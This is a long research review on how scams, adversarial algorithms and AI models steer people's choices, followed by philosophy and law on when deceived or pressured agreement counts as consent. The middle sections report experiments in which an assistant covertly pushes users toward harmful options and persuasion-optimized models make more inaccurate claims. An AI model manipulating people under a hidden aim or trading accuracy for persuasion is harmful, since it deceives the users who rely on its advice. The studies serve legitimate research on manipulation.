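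According to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026), people in the United States reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that began on social media, up from $261 million in 2020. More than 40% of those who lost money on social media had ordered something they saw in an advertisement. Investment scams, many of which began with an advertisement or a post, accounted for $1.1 billion of the losses. Losses to scams that began on Meta's platforms included about $794 million on Facebook, $425 million on WhatsApp and $234 million on Instagram, according to Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026).

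The FTC's total includes scams that involved no advertisement. In one case Reuters describes, a hacker took over the Facebook account of a Canadian air force recruiter and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scheme. A former army colleague lost C$40,000, and at least four other military colleagues lost money. The hacker benefited from familiarity more than an unknown advertiser could. The former army colleague told Reuters that his guard was down because he thought he was talking to a trusted friend.

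Rising losses also don't show that people have become easier to fool, since losses depend partly on how many scams a platform lets through, which can change quickly. In the second half of 2024, a Meta team cut the share of the company's Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, which Stone said was always meant to be temporary, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%.

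## Machines built to change what people choose or believe

Advertisers often cannot tell which of their messages worked, and fraudsters do not publish their failures. Researchers who build a program solely to steer people avoid both problems, because they can set its strength and record every response. Participants in these experiments have done tasks ranging from picking squares on a screen to forming opinions about government policy. The experiments are the most direct tests of whether success keeps rising as an optimizer gets stronger, although participants rarely had much to lose.

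### Training an adversary on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built an attacker to influence simple choices. In their first task, participants chose between two squares 100 times. After each choice they saw a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face, worth nothing. The attacker was designed to make them prefer one square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not simply assign more to the target.

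The researchers built the attacker in three steps.

1. They trained a neural network to imitate people, using the choices of 484 people who had done the task without this attacker. The network predicted a person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards.
2. They froze the network and trained a second program, the adversary, against it. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The adversary earned one whenever the simulated person chose the target, and it could practise far longer than any real person would sit still.
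3. They tested the finished adversary on new people. The network kept a running summary of what each person had seen and done, and the adversary used that summary to decide where to put the next reward.

If $a_t$ is the choice in round $t$ and $g$ is the target, the adversary's training maximized

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{100}\mathbf{1}(a_t=g)\right]$$

within the limit of 25 rewards per square.

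The 157 people who faced the adversary chose the target 70% of the time. In simulations, the adversary placed the target's rewards in rounds when the person was likely to choose the target, and used up the other square's rewards in rounds when the person was unlikely to choose that square. Participants reasonably favoured the square that had given them more rewards, but the adversary had controlled when each square offered a reward.

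The adversary's success depended on training against a realistic model of how people choose. It steered the network that imitated people to the target choice 76.4% of the time, while another adversary, trained against a simple textbook learning rule, managed only 58.1% against the same network. Real people were harder to steer, but about three quarters of the predicted effect carried over (20 of the 26 points above an even split), so the network was a fairly good substitute for people in rehearsing an attack.

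In the second task, participants pressed a key when they saw a common shape and held back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and got no information about how each person was responding. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average in 350 rounds, compared with 9.5 for people who saw a random order. With so little control, the adversary raised the error rate slightly, from 2.7% to 3.3%.

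The third task was a game of trust. In each of ten rounds, an investor received 20 units of money and could send some to a partner. The experimenter tripled whatever the investor sent, and the partner decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximize its own earnings as the partner took significantly more from 209 human investors than a partner that repaid at random. The adversary repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Nobody programmed this tactic, which resembles the way Maurer's con men let their victims win before the large bet. The same method can also steer people towards a fair result. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained an adversary to make the two players' earnings equal, it narrowed the gap in games with another 155 people.

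### A simpler attacker did just as well

A later contest used the first of these tasks to compare many attacking algorithms, pairing each of 3,521 people with one of them. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem designed the winner around the idea that people like regularity, and describe it in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025). Their algorithm rewarded the target square at regular intervals that slowly grew longer, and broke the pattern whenever the person tried the other square. People chose the target 69.8% of the time.

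Two very different attackers thus ended up near 70%, which suggests that success on this task levels off there. But the two groups did not compete on the same participants, and neither showed that its method was the best possible. The rule of 25 rewards per square also limits every attacker, whereas a swindler can stage as many small wins as the budget allows.

The winning algorithm cost participants very little. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28 rewards on average and the rest won 24.6, a difference of about three cents. People had little reason to look for a trick, so the plateau may not hold where mistakes are expensive.

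### Altered images

Attacks on human vision have been weaker, probably because attackers lack a good model of it. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues reported that pictures altered to fool classifiers could also mislead people who saw them only briefly. Veerabadran and colleagues, in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), found that subtle alterations shifted people's choices by a few percentage points but affected machines far more.

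An attacker who searches a classifier for errors will mostly find errors that people do not share. The November 2026 study supports this, since even classifiers hardened against attack disagreed with people about the most difficult images. The small effects on people may therefore be due as much to using a classifier as a stand-in for them as to human eyesight. Similarly, the adversary trained on the wrong learner was weak because that learner and the real target made different errors.

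### An adviser with a hidden aim

Many people now ask AI assistants for advice, and whoever controls an assistant can slant that advice. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an assistant secretly favours a bad option. The 233 participants imagined themselves in three situations, either shopping decisions or emotional problems such as a quarrel with a friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For a shopper, the harmful options might be a suspiciously cheap product with few reviews, a product that was over budget, and a product whose subscription would later take it over budget.

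Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant built on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. One version of the assistant tried to help. A second had instructions to steer the participant covertly towards a particular harmful option. A third had the same instructions plus a list of established psychological tactics, such as flattery and false urgency.

| Assistant | Shopping: shifted to a harmful option | Shopping: shifted to the best option | Emotional: shifted to a harmful option | Emotional: shifted to the best option |
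|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and listed tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The assistant with a hidden aim produced more harmful shifts than the neutral assistant, by 33 percentage points in shopping and 30 in emotional problems. These figures include people who moved from one harmful option to another, not only those who gave up a good one.

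The list of tactics added nothing measurable, but this is only modest evidence that the effect of manipulation levels off. In shopping, each of the two manipulative assistants talked to only 38 people, who made 114 choices in total, so the data are compatible with a gain of about ten points from the tactics. The assistant without the list was also equipped to manipulate, because it had the participant's personality scores and instructions to consider the vulnerabilities that went with them.

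The tactics may also have made some shoppers suspicious. Without being asked, 13% of those who talked to the second assistant mentioned signs that it was trying to influence them, compared with 29% for the third. The groups were small enough that chance could explain the difference, but it would fit the vigilance explanation, which says that people notice more when the effort to persuade them is more obvious.

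This experiment is stronger evidence of manipulation than the others, in the sense of influence that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits a weakness in it. The product descriptions contained the warning signs. The assistant with the list of tactics mostly made the harmful option sound pleasant, drew attention away from its drawbacks or excused them. Only 4% of its replies about shopping used invented information.

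The shoppers, however, were spending imaginary money on nameless products, with nobody else to ask. People with their own money at stake might have checked more carefully. More than a quarter of those who received honest advice also moved to a harmful option, so many of the preferences were probably weak. In the emotional scenarios, the option counted as best was the one supported by research on coping, and a participant could reasonably disagree.

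### Convincing explanations for wrong answers

An assistant can also mislead people by explaining a wrong answer well. For *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people exam questions with an AI's answer and explanation. Each person saw 10 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, and rated their trust in each from 1 to 7. An LLM wrote the explanations in various styles, and the researchers discarded the least convincing ones.

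After each rating, participants gave the main reason for it. In about 65% of cases they named the explanation, and those ratings barely differed between wrong answers (4.53 on average) and right ones (4.59). When people relied on their own knowledge, they rated right answers higher, at 5.76 on average compared with 4.47 for wrong ones.

Sorting the answers by stated reason makes the failure look more complete than it was. Someone who recognises a mistake will probably credit their own knowledge, so that success isn't counted in the first group. Across both groups, average trust was about 4.5 for wrong answers and 4.9 for right ones, which is still a small gap on a scale of this length.

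Explanations with citations or statistics and a neutral tone tended to be the most convincing. In everyday life these are useful signs of expertise, but an LLM can add them to any answer. People trusted wrong answers explained in the most convincing style 0.91 points more than they trusted right answers. But Fan and colleagues tested 126 combinations, with an average of about 49 ratings of wrong answers for each, so some of the top style's lead is probably due to chance.

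Participants spent about 45 minutes on average on all 40 answers, so they had little time to check each one. At that pace, believing a plausible explanation is a reasonable response to limited information. The experiment shows that a good explanation is weak evidence of a right answer when someone chooses the answer first and writes the explanation afterwards.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

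The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 LLMs. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that averaged about nine minutes. Across all conditions, a conversation moved opinion 9.4 points towards the side the LLM argued for.

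The researchers then varied how much optimization went into the persuader.

| Change to the persuader | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Choosing the most promising of several replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most promising of several replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
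| Personalizing the arguments | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a separate model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the software sent the one that the separate model scored highest. This made a small open model, which could run on a laptop, as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. It helped the commercial models less, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar.

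More computing power helped, but each further gain cost more. On the fitted line, multiplying training computation by $k$ adds

$$1.59\log_{10}k$$

points, so each extra point requires about 4.3 times as much computation. The line has no ceiling, but it offers little prospect of a sudden jump from scale alone. Among the commercial models, the link with size was too weak to separate from chance. Differences in how developers trained them after the initial stage mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released less than eight months apart, differed by 3.5 points.

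Personalization did little to make the model more persuasive, even when the model had a person's stated reasons for their view. That fits the phishing experiments in which extra personal details did not reliably bring more clicks. Some well-known psychological techniques, such as framing an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than telling the model to be persuasive.

The most persuasive combination of model, prompt, training and personalization would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Under these conditions the LLMs made 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across the whole study. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

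The inaccurate claims seem to be a side effect of making so many claims, not the source of the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. Optimizing a model only to change opinions can therefore make it less truthful, even if the falsehoods don't make it more persuasive.

### AI against champion debaters

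None of this shows whether AI persuades better than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly, using six models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Participants discussed one of ten British policies by text without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

| Persuader | Number of people | Average shift in opinion (points) |
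|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| AI | | 12.9 |

None of the human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average, despite careful selection and preparation. The tournament began with 1,154 workers and kept roughly the best tenth. The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

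Next, 43 debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their average rose by one point, which could easily be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held it to similar speeds and lengths, it no longer did better than the coached debaters. This suggests that its advantage came from how much it could write, with little sign that it had found hidden weaknesses in human reasoning.

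Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the number of checkable claims explains much of the difference. Slowing the AI cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12 and reduced its effect by 4.2 points. If the drop in claims accounted for the whole reduction, each doubling of the number of claims would add about 2.6 points. The earlier study had estimated 0.30 points per claim. At that rate, 25 extra claims would have added 7.5 points. The smaller gain of 4.2 points is a sign of diminishing returns, although the two studies differed in other ways.

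The number of claims cannot be the whole explanation. The coached debaters made only four or five per conversation. If each doubling of the number of claims added 2.6 points, the slowed AI should have beaten them by more than three points, but the two tied. The debaters' claims seem to have been more persuasive individually, perhaps because they chose better ones or connected them better to what the other person had written.

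The newer models also scored only slightly higher than the older ones. The most persuasive model in the 2025 experiments averaged 11.8 points, close to the 12.9 for AI in 2026. This is weak evidence of a plateau because the issues and comparison groups were different, but it suggests that persuasion in short conversations has improved more slowly than many other AI abilities.

### Whether people respond to the truth

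Changing one's mind after hearing 37 relevant claims may be reasonable. People would be responding well to information if accurate claims moved them more than inaccurate ones, but in the 2026 experiments both were about equally associated with persuasion. People were also barely more likely to feel that a partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Vigilance towards individual claims therefore appears to have had very little effect.

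The researchers offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade better, and some reflect worse on the listener than others. One is that each claim may add a little to the case, which is how evidence should work if the claims are true and the listener allows for the speaker's bias. Another is that people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of how strong the case is. That sign is useful when arguments take effort to find, but an LLM can produce them for either side with almost no effort.

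A longer list may also be more likely to contain the one argument that convinces a particular person. This is the toy case of many message variants, but with all the attempts in one conversation. If each claim had an independent 5% chance of succeeding, 12 claims would give a 46% chance that at least one did, and 37 claims would give 85%. Nobody has yet separated these three explanations, and all may be partly right.

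Research on conspiracy theories shows that AI can persuade people in both directions. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracies, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite this as a case where fact-dense argument was particularly effective. The result suggests that people with strange beliefs can still respond to reasons. But in 2026 Costello and colleagues found that LLMs can also effectively persuade people to believe conspiracies, so openness to argument protects people only when something else ensures that the arguments are honest.

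### Outside the paid conversation

Lin and colleagues reported in 2025 that conversations with AI can shift voters' preferences, whereas ordinary campaign contact before a general election has a near-zero effect. Part of the difference comes from the setting. In the 2025 experiments, reading a single 200-word message written by an LLM moved opinions by about seven points, without any conversation. Paid participants read attentively and gave their opinion immediately afterwards, often on policies they had thought little about. A campaign has to compete for attention, and voters have usually chosen a party already.

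The effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026, the researchers recontacted participants from the newer experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Whether repeated conversations would sustain the change is unknown.

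Persuasion that fades can still be profitable if people act on it straight away. In the last of the 2026 experiments, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional fundraisers, whose firm had raised money for the same charity. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence, compared with a conversation about something else. When participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

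These donations went to a real charity, and giving a few extra pence to one is hardly a failure of judgment. People might also check what they had heard if larger sums were involved. The romance-baiting experiment tested a longer relationship, in which an LLM spent a week building trust, but the only request was to install a harmless app. No experiment has combined a long relationship, a strong model and a request that would cost the participant a lot of money, and researchers could not ethically run one with real losses.

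## Consent given under deceit or pressure, and what exactly fails

Most fraud victims agree to what happens to them. They send the money or type the password themselves, and often leave a clear record of doing so. Whether they consented depends on how the other party obtained their agreement, so the record alone doesn't prove consent. How the agreement was obtained also helps to show which part of the victim's judgment failed.

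### When agreement counts as consent

Consent makes an act permissible that would otherwise be wrong. It distinguishes surgery from assault and a gift from a theft. Philosophers and lawyers usually call consent valid only if the person has the relevant information, is free from undue pressure and has the capacity to decide. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* lists much the same conditions: understanding, voluntariness and competence.

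In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers matches each condition of valid consent with something that defeats it. Fraud undermines knowledge, coercion undermines freedom, and incapacity undermines competence. The person can still say yes in every case. An investor who believes in a fake trading platform gives the bank a clear instruction, a blackmail victim hands over the money, and someone with severe dementia may sign a will.

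Sommers borrows the legal theorist Peter Westen's distinction between factual consent, a state of mind in which someone goes along with a proposal, and legal consent, which changes what other people are allowed to do. A visible "yes" is a reliable cue of valid consent as long as most people ask honestly. But like a uniform or a familiar voice, it can appear without what it usually indicates.

The information condition is the hardest to state exactly, because nobody knows everything about what they agree to. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* gives the example of a volunteer in a vaccine trial, who can't know everything about the vaccine because the trial exists to study it. Ignorance alone therefore can't invalidate consent.

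Bromwich and Millum separate what a person must understand from what the other party must disclose. Suppose two people buy houses that have termites. One seller lied about the termites, and the other didn't know about them. Both buyers hold the same false belief, but only the lying seller interfered with the buyer's decision. On this account, the lie can invalidate consent even where the same false belief would not if the seller had been honest.

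### Telling deception, coercion and manipulation apart

Deception works by giving someone a false belief, while coercion usually works by threatening to make the consequences of refusal worse. Coercion doesn't require a false belief, since a blackmail victim may understand the situation perfectly.

Manipulation is harder to define. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), the philosopher Robert Noggle compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that other people can adjust. Manipulators try to move the levers away from the settings they think are correct. A friend who makes you more afraid of a road because she thinks it is dangerous is trying to improve your judgment. A salesman who stirs up a fear he considers groundless in order to sell you an alarm is manipulating you. The same words can be sincere or manipulative, depending on what the speaker believes.

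In a later survey, Noggle sorts theories of manipulation into three groups. Some define it as influence that bypasses reason, others as a kind of trickery, and others as pressure that falls short of coercion.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Online Manipulation* that manipulation is distinctive because it is hidden. A manipulator covertly influences someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. They count deception as one way of doing this, but not coercion, because its victims know what is happening to them. They think digital services are especially well placed to manipulate people, because these services collect information about their users' weaknesses and people stop noticing technology they use every day.

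Susser and colleagues would not call a website manipulative for asking a customer five times to subscribe, because it hides nothing, but it could be manipulative under a theory based on pressure. An AI adviser that has a hidden aim and plays down a product's drawbacks is easier to classify as manipulative under any of these accounts, even if everything it tells the shopper is true.

Real frauds combine several methods. The operators of the big con lied about the bet, played on the victim's greed and rushed him so that he had no time to seek advice. Consent can fail in very different ways under these methods. A deceived person agrees because he misjudges the situation, whereas a coerced person may judge it correctly and give in anyway.

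### Handing over an unlocked phone

Even a polite request can put strong pressure on people. In Sommers and Bohns's *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (2019), an experimenter in a psychology laboratory asked students to unlock their phones and hand them over. The experimenter's only explanation was that the phone would leave the room for a moment "to check for some things". Of 103 students, 100 agreed.

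Another 100 students sat in the same laboratory and imagined the same experimenter making the request. Only 28% of them thought they would hand over their phones, and 14% thought a reasonable person would. They also overestimated how free people would feel to refuse. On a scale from 1 to 7, their predictions averaged 4.1, while students who had faced the request rated their freedom at 3.3 on average.

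The experimenters were undergraduates in ordinary clothes, and they did not argue with anyone who refused. According to their notes, 56 students handed over their phones without hesitating. Another 28 asked a question first, often only to clarify the instructions. Fewer than ten students asked why the experimenter wanted the phone.

This fits poorly with the vigilance explanation, which relies partly on people checking when they are asked for money or access. Here the request prompted very few checks. The attack also took almost no effort, so a more skilled attacker could hardly have done better.

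A second experiment tested whether people would refuse more often if they knew they could. Some students heard that they had the right to refuse and that refusing would not affect their participation or payment.

| | No notice | Told they could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Handed over an unlocked phone | 90% | 83% |
| Predicted that they would | 12% | 30% |

Of the students who heard the notice, 81% were sure they could refuse without penalty, compared with 30% of those who did not hear it. But the seven-point drop in compliance could easily be due to chance, and students who heard the notice did not report feeling significantly freer. Sommers and Bohns conclude that people comply for social reasons, such as not wanting to imply that the person asking is untrustworthy, and that information does little to weaken those reasons. Their experiment, with 52 students in one group and 53 in the other,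 is too small to settle this, since the 95% confidence interval runs from an increase in compliance of about 5 points to a reduction of about 20.

Complying may also have been fairly sensible, since university experimenters seldom steal data and a student who assumed the request was legitimate would have been right. The low ratings of freedom are better evidence of pressure than the compliance rate is, because someone who is happy to help has no reason to report that saying no was hard.

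Later work has found the same gap between prediction and behaviour. Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, asked people to let an experimenter read the search history on their phones. Of those who imagined the request, 27% said they would agree, but 92% of those who faced it did. The gap also appeared with bag searches, and in a more representative sample where people could earn money for accurate predictions.

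Drivers agree to police searches at similar rates. In one six-month period in 2006, Los Angeles police asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search them or their cars, and all but three agreed. Sommers and Bohns offered 99 people a dollar for correctly guessing the percentage who agreed, and the average guess was 65%. In Illinois, about 85% of white drivers and 88% of minority drivers agreed to searches between 2015 and 2018, according to the EFF, a digital rights group. Drivers have more reason than students to fear refusing, so these figures probably reflect fear as well as politeness.

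### Websites designed to get a yes

Websites can pressure people without anyone being present, through layouts that push them towards choices they might not otherwise make. Designers call these layouts "dark patterns". In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered American adults a paid plan to protect their data and identity. Some saw a simple choice between accepting and declining. A mild version made declining slightly harder, for example by labelling acceptance as the recommended option. An aggressive version added further obstacles, including screens people had to sit through before they could refuse. The researchers told participants afterwards that the plan was not real.

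Slides by Strahilevitz, published by California's privacy agency (CPPA, 2022), give the results in two ways because some people did not finish the survey.

| Design | Accepted, among people who finished | Accepted, counting people who left as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Simple choice | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark pattern | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark pattern | 42% | 37% |

More pressure got more people to accept, but it also drove others away. The difference between the two columns implies that about 12% of people left the aggressive version. Luguri and Strahilevitz also found that the aggressive design provoked a strong backlash and the mild one did not. A company that wants to keep its customers may therefore make more money by stopping at mild pressure, much as a fraudster stops when further effort no longer pays. In that case, a less patient company could push people further than the designs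 they usually meet.

A second experiment compared individual tactics. Hiding information, asking confusingly worded questions and making refusal laborious all worked well, but telling people that they had to act immediately did not. Hidden prices and confusing questions prevent consent from being informed. Making refusal laborious leaves people fully informed, but refusing then seems more trouble than it is worth.

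Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) found something similar outside a survey, using a browser extension that randomly changed the cookie notices people saw on ordinary websites. Hiding the options behind an extra click raised acceptance more than any other dark pattern, and purely visual changes had smaller effects. Even without dark patterns, people accepted all cookies more than half the time, far above the 11% who took the paid plan in the survey when the choice was simple. Many of them may have cared little about cookies, in which case an extra click would be enough to determine their choice.

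In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle an FTC case over Prime, its subscription service. The FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people without their informed consent and had deliberately made it hard to cancel. According to the complaint, cancelling on the website took at least six clicks across four pages, through a process that Amazon employees called "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. Amazon did not admit wrongdoing.

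Amazon's settlement over Prime set aside $1.5 billion for refunds to an estimated 35 million customers, or about $43 each. A loss of that size gives each customer little reason to complain. The 35 million figure can't show how often the deception worked, because it includes people who tried to cancel and failed as well as people who enrolled by mistake, and many other customers wanted Prime. The people eligible for refunds had clicked a button that enrolled them, and in Amazon's records their clicks looked much like those of customers who wanted the service.

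### Many people think a deceived person has consented

On the standard philosophical view, a serious lie invalidates consent. Sommers tested whether ordinary Americans agree. In one story in *Commonsense Consent*, a couple ask whether a house has termites, and the seller falsely says it does not. Respondents rated how far the buyers had consented to the purchase, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"), and the average was 73.

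Stories about sex, police searches, surgery and medical research gave similar results. In one, a man told a woman who refused to sleep with married men that he was unmarried, when in fact he was married. The average rating of her consent was 77, and only 12% of respondents rated it below 50. They still rated the wrongness of his behaviour at 85 out of 100. The lowest average consent rating for any of these stories was 49, for one in which a man concealed that he had HIV and infected his partner.

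To test whether respondents meant only that the person had said yes, Sommers compared the lie about marriage with a threat to reveal an embarrassing secret, after another group had judged the two about equally wrong. The woman agreed in both stories, but the average consent rating was 76 for the lie and 31 for the threat. Respondents often explained that the deceived woman could have refused and that the threatened woman had no real choice. In a further version, respondents also judged agreement obtained by getting her very drunk to be much less consensual than agreement obtained by a lie.

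Sommers also tested whether people give moral weight to consent obtained by deception. In the scenario, a surgeon performed an unwanted operation on a patient's foot, either after she refused it or after she agreed because he lied that her insurance would pay. Respondents thought he deserved less punishment for operating if he had lied (5.0 on a seven-point scale, against 6.2 if she had refused).

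That experiment also suggests a limit to Sommers's conclusion. The average consent rating for the deceived patient was 42, below the middle of the scale. When respondents acted as jurors, 60% said the surgeon had committed battery, which their instructions defined as intentionally touching someone without authorization. Many people evidently give some weight to agreement obtained by deceit without treating it as full permission.

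Sommers favors the explanation that people distinguish lies about the essence of an act from lies about something incidental to it. Someone who eats a poisoned chocolate has agreed to eat a sweet, which is a different act from taking poison. A patient who is wrong about her insurance still gets the operation she expected. American and English common law draws a loosely similar line between fraud about the act itself and fraud about the reasons for it.

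This explanation needs a way to identify the essence of an act without asking about consent, or it would be circular. Sommers (2023), in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, tried two linguistic tests of how people mentally divide up actions. The "by" test, based on how people describe doing one thing by doing another, predicted their judgments of consent, but a test of what someone was "basically doing" did not. The idea of essence therefore has some independent support, but that support depends on how one measures essence.

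Tilton and Ichikawa (2021) make the lay view look less strange. In *Not What I Agreed To*, they argue that a deceived person can give valid consent, but to something other than what happened. On this account, the wrong lies in the mismatch between what the person agreed to and what was done, and minor lies may leave no mismatch. Respondents could then be right that the person consented, even if philosophers are also right that the other party lacked permission for what they did. Bromwich and Millum would put more weight on the lie itself, because it interferes with a decision that the deceived person was entitled to make.

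Sommers suggests that some fraud victims may not complain because they believe they gave valid consent. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) found that contract terms people had not read still affected them badly after they discovered that a seller had deceived them. A signature may therefore give a swindler some protection even after the victim learns the truth. This might be another reason so few of Maurer's victims went to the police.

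### Payments that are authorised and wrongful

British law has had to decide how to treat consent to a payment when that consent was obtained by deceit. If a thief uses a stolen password, the payment is unauthorised and the bank normally has to refund it. In "authorised push payment" fraud, customers send the money themselves because a fraudster has deceived them, for example by posing as the police or a seller.

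In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), fraudsters had deceived a woman into instructing her bank to send £700,000 abroad. The UK Supreme Court held that the bank's basic duty was to carry out her instruction. The court found that the instruction was still hers despite the deception, so she had legally authorised the payment.

Since October 2024, however, Britain's Payment Systems Regulator has required banks and other payment firms to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The rules cover transfers within the UK, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. Firms can refuse customers who were grossly negligent, for instance in ignoring a specific warning, unless a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves.

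The law treats the same payment as both authorised and wrongful, without contradiction. The instruction was valid between the customer and the bank, which had deceived nobody, but it gave the fraudster no right to the money. Bromwich and Millum's disclosure requirement helps explain why, since it concerns the conduct of whoever asks for consent, and only the fraudster lied. The reimbursement rules separately settle who should bear the loss when the fraudster has disappeared. Payment firms can do more than most customers to detect suspicious transfers and close the accounts that receive them.

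### Did the belief fail, or the concept?

The argument that human judgment is untested faces the serious objection that scams prove only that people can be misinformed. Someone who sends their savings to a fake broker believes that the broker is honest, licensed and successful. If those beliefs were true, trusting the broker would be reasonable. On this view, the victim has applied a sound concept of trust to false beliefs, much as a working calculator gives the wrong total when someone types in the wrong numbers.

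The objection can be stated in terms of the judge's verdict $J(x)$ on a case $x$. Let $b(x)$ be what the judge believes about the case, and let $C$ be the standard that turns those beliefs into a verdict, so that

$$J(x)=C\big(b(x)\big).$$

A verdict can be wrong because the beliefs $b(x)$ omit or distort something important about $x$, or because the concept $C$ gives the wrong answer even when those beliefs are accurate. Only the second is a failure of the concept. The error rate under attack counts both, so the objection does not make people any safer. It does affect what would protect them, because accurate information can correct a belief but may not fix a faulty concept.

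One way to separate the two is to supply the missing facts and see whether the judgment recovers.

### A bystander who knows the facts

Suppose a daughter finds out that her father's broker has no licence and keeps refusing withdrawals. She has the same concept of trust as her father but better information, and that is enough for her to tell him to stop. Similarly, in the week-long romance-baiting experiment, nearly all participants identified the LLM once they knew one of their partners was artificial. In ordinary scams, then, the bystander's case supports the objection.

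The students who only imagined handing over their phones were also bystanders, and they judged badly. They knew the words of the request and had met the experimenter, but they did not know how hard it would feel to refuse. Their mistake was about psychology, so it does not show that they had the wrong standard for deciding when consent is free.

Respondents in *Commonsense Consent* are a more difficult case, because they knew everything relevant from the stories, including the lie. If the standard philosophical view is correct, many of them had the facts right but applied a faulty concept of consent. But nobody pressured them, and they presumably held the same view before the survey. Their answers therefore don't show that an attacker can break a sound concept, though they may reveal a lasting weakness that fraudsters can use, since people who think a victim consented have less reason to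 step in.

### A victim who keeps paying after a warning

Some victims are told the crucial fact and pay anyway. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (Tan, See and Kok, 2025) cites documented cases in which bank staff tried and failed to dissuade customers from sending money to probable fraudsters. If the customer heard the truth, false beliefs may no longer seem to be to blame for the payment.

But with one extra lie, a fraudster can prepare the victim to dismiss a warning. To use invented numbers, suppose a customer is 95% sure that an investment is genuine. If banks warn about 60% of fraudulent transfers and only 3% of genuine ones, a warning should lower that confidence to about 49%. Now suppose the fraudster has said in advance that banks hate losing deposits and warn about 60% of genuine investments too. If the customer believes this, the warning is no evidence of fraud, and even a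 perfectly logical person would remain 95% sure.

In this version the concept of trust still works, but the fraudster has more thoroughly corrupted the beliefs it relies on. Other victims may take the warning seriously and pay anyway. Tan and colleagues point to strong emotion and to the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to keep spending because one has already spent. A victim who keeps paying but would tell a friend in the same position to stop still has a sound standard and is failing to apply it to themselves.

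Victims who accept that the warning was accurate but would still advise the friend to pay would be much better evidence of a failing concept. Nobody seems to have systematically asked warned victims what they would advise. Reports of failed warnings are also weak evidence of how often warnings fail, because customers who listen to the bank and cancel the transfer rarely become case studies.

### Someone who knows the facts and gives in

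The objection is weakest for people who have no relevant false belief. Most of the students who heard that they could refuse without penalty believed it, and most of them still handed over their phones. A customer who gives up on the fourth page of a cancellation process may also know exactly what the subscription costs.

People can give in to pressure without misjudging the request. In the second phone experiment, 17 students handed over their phones and then said that a reasonable person would not have done so. They still held a standard by which handing over the phone was a mistake, but they failed to act on it. An observer who treats such a "yes" as proof of consent makes a further error, because pressure makes agreement an unreliable sign of consent.

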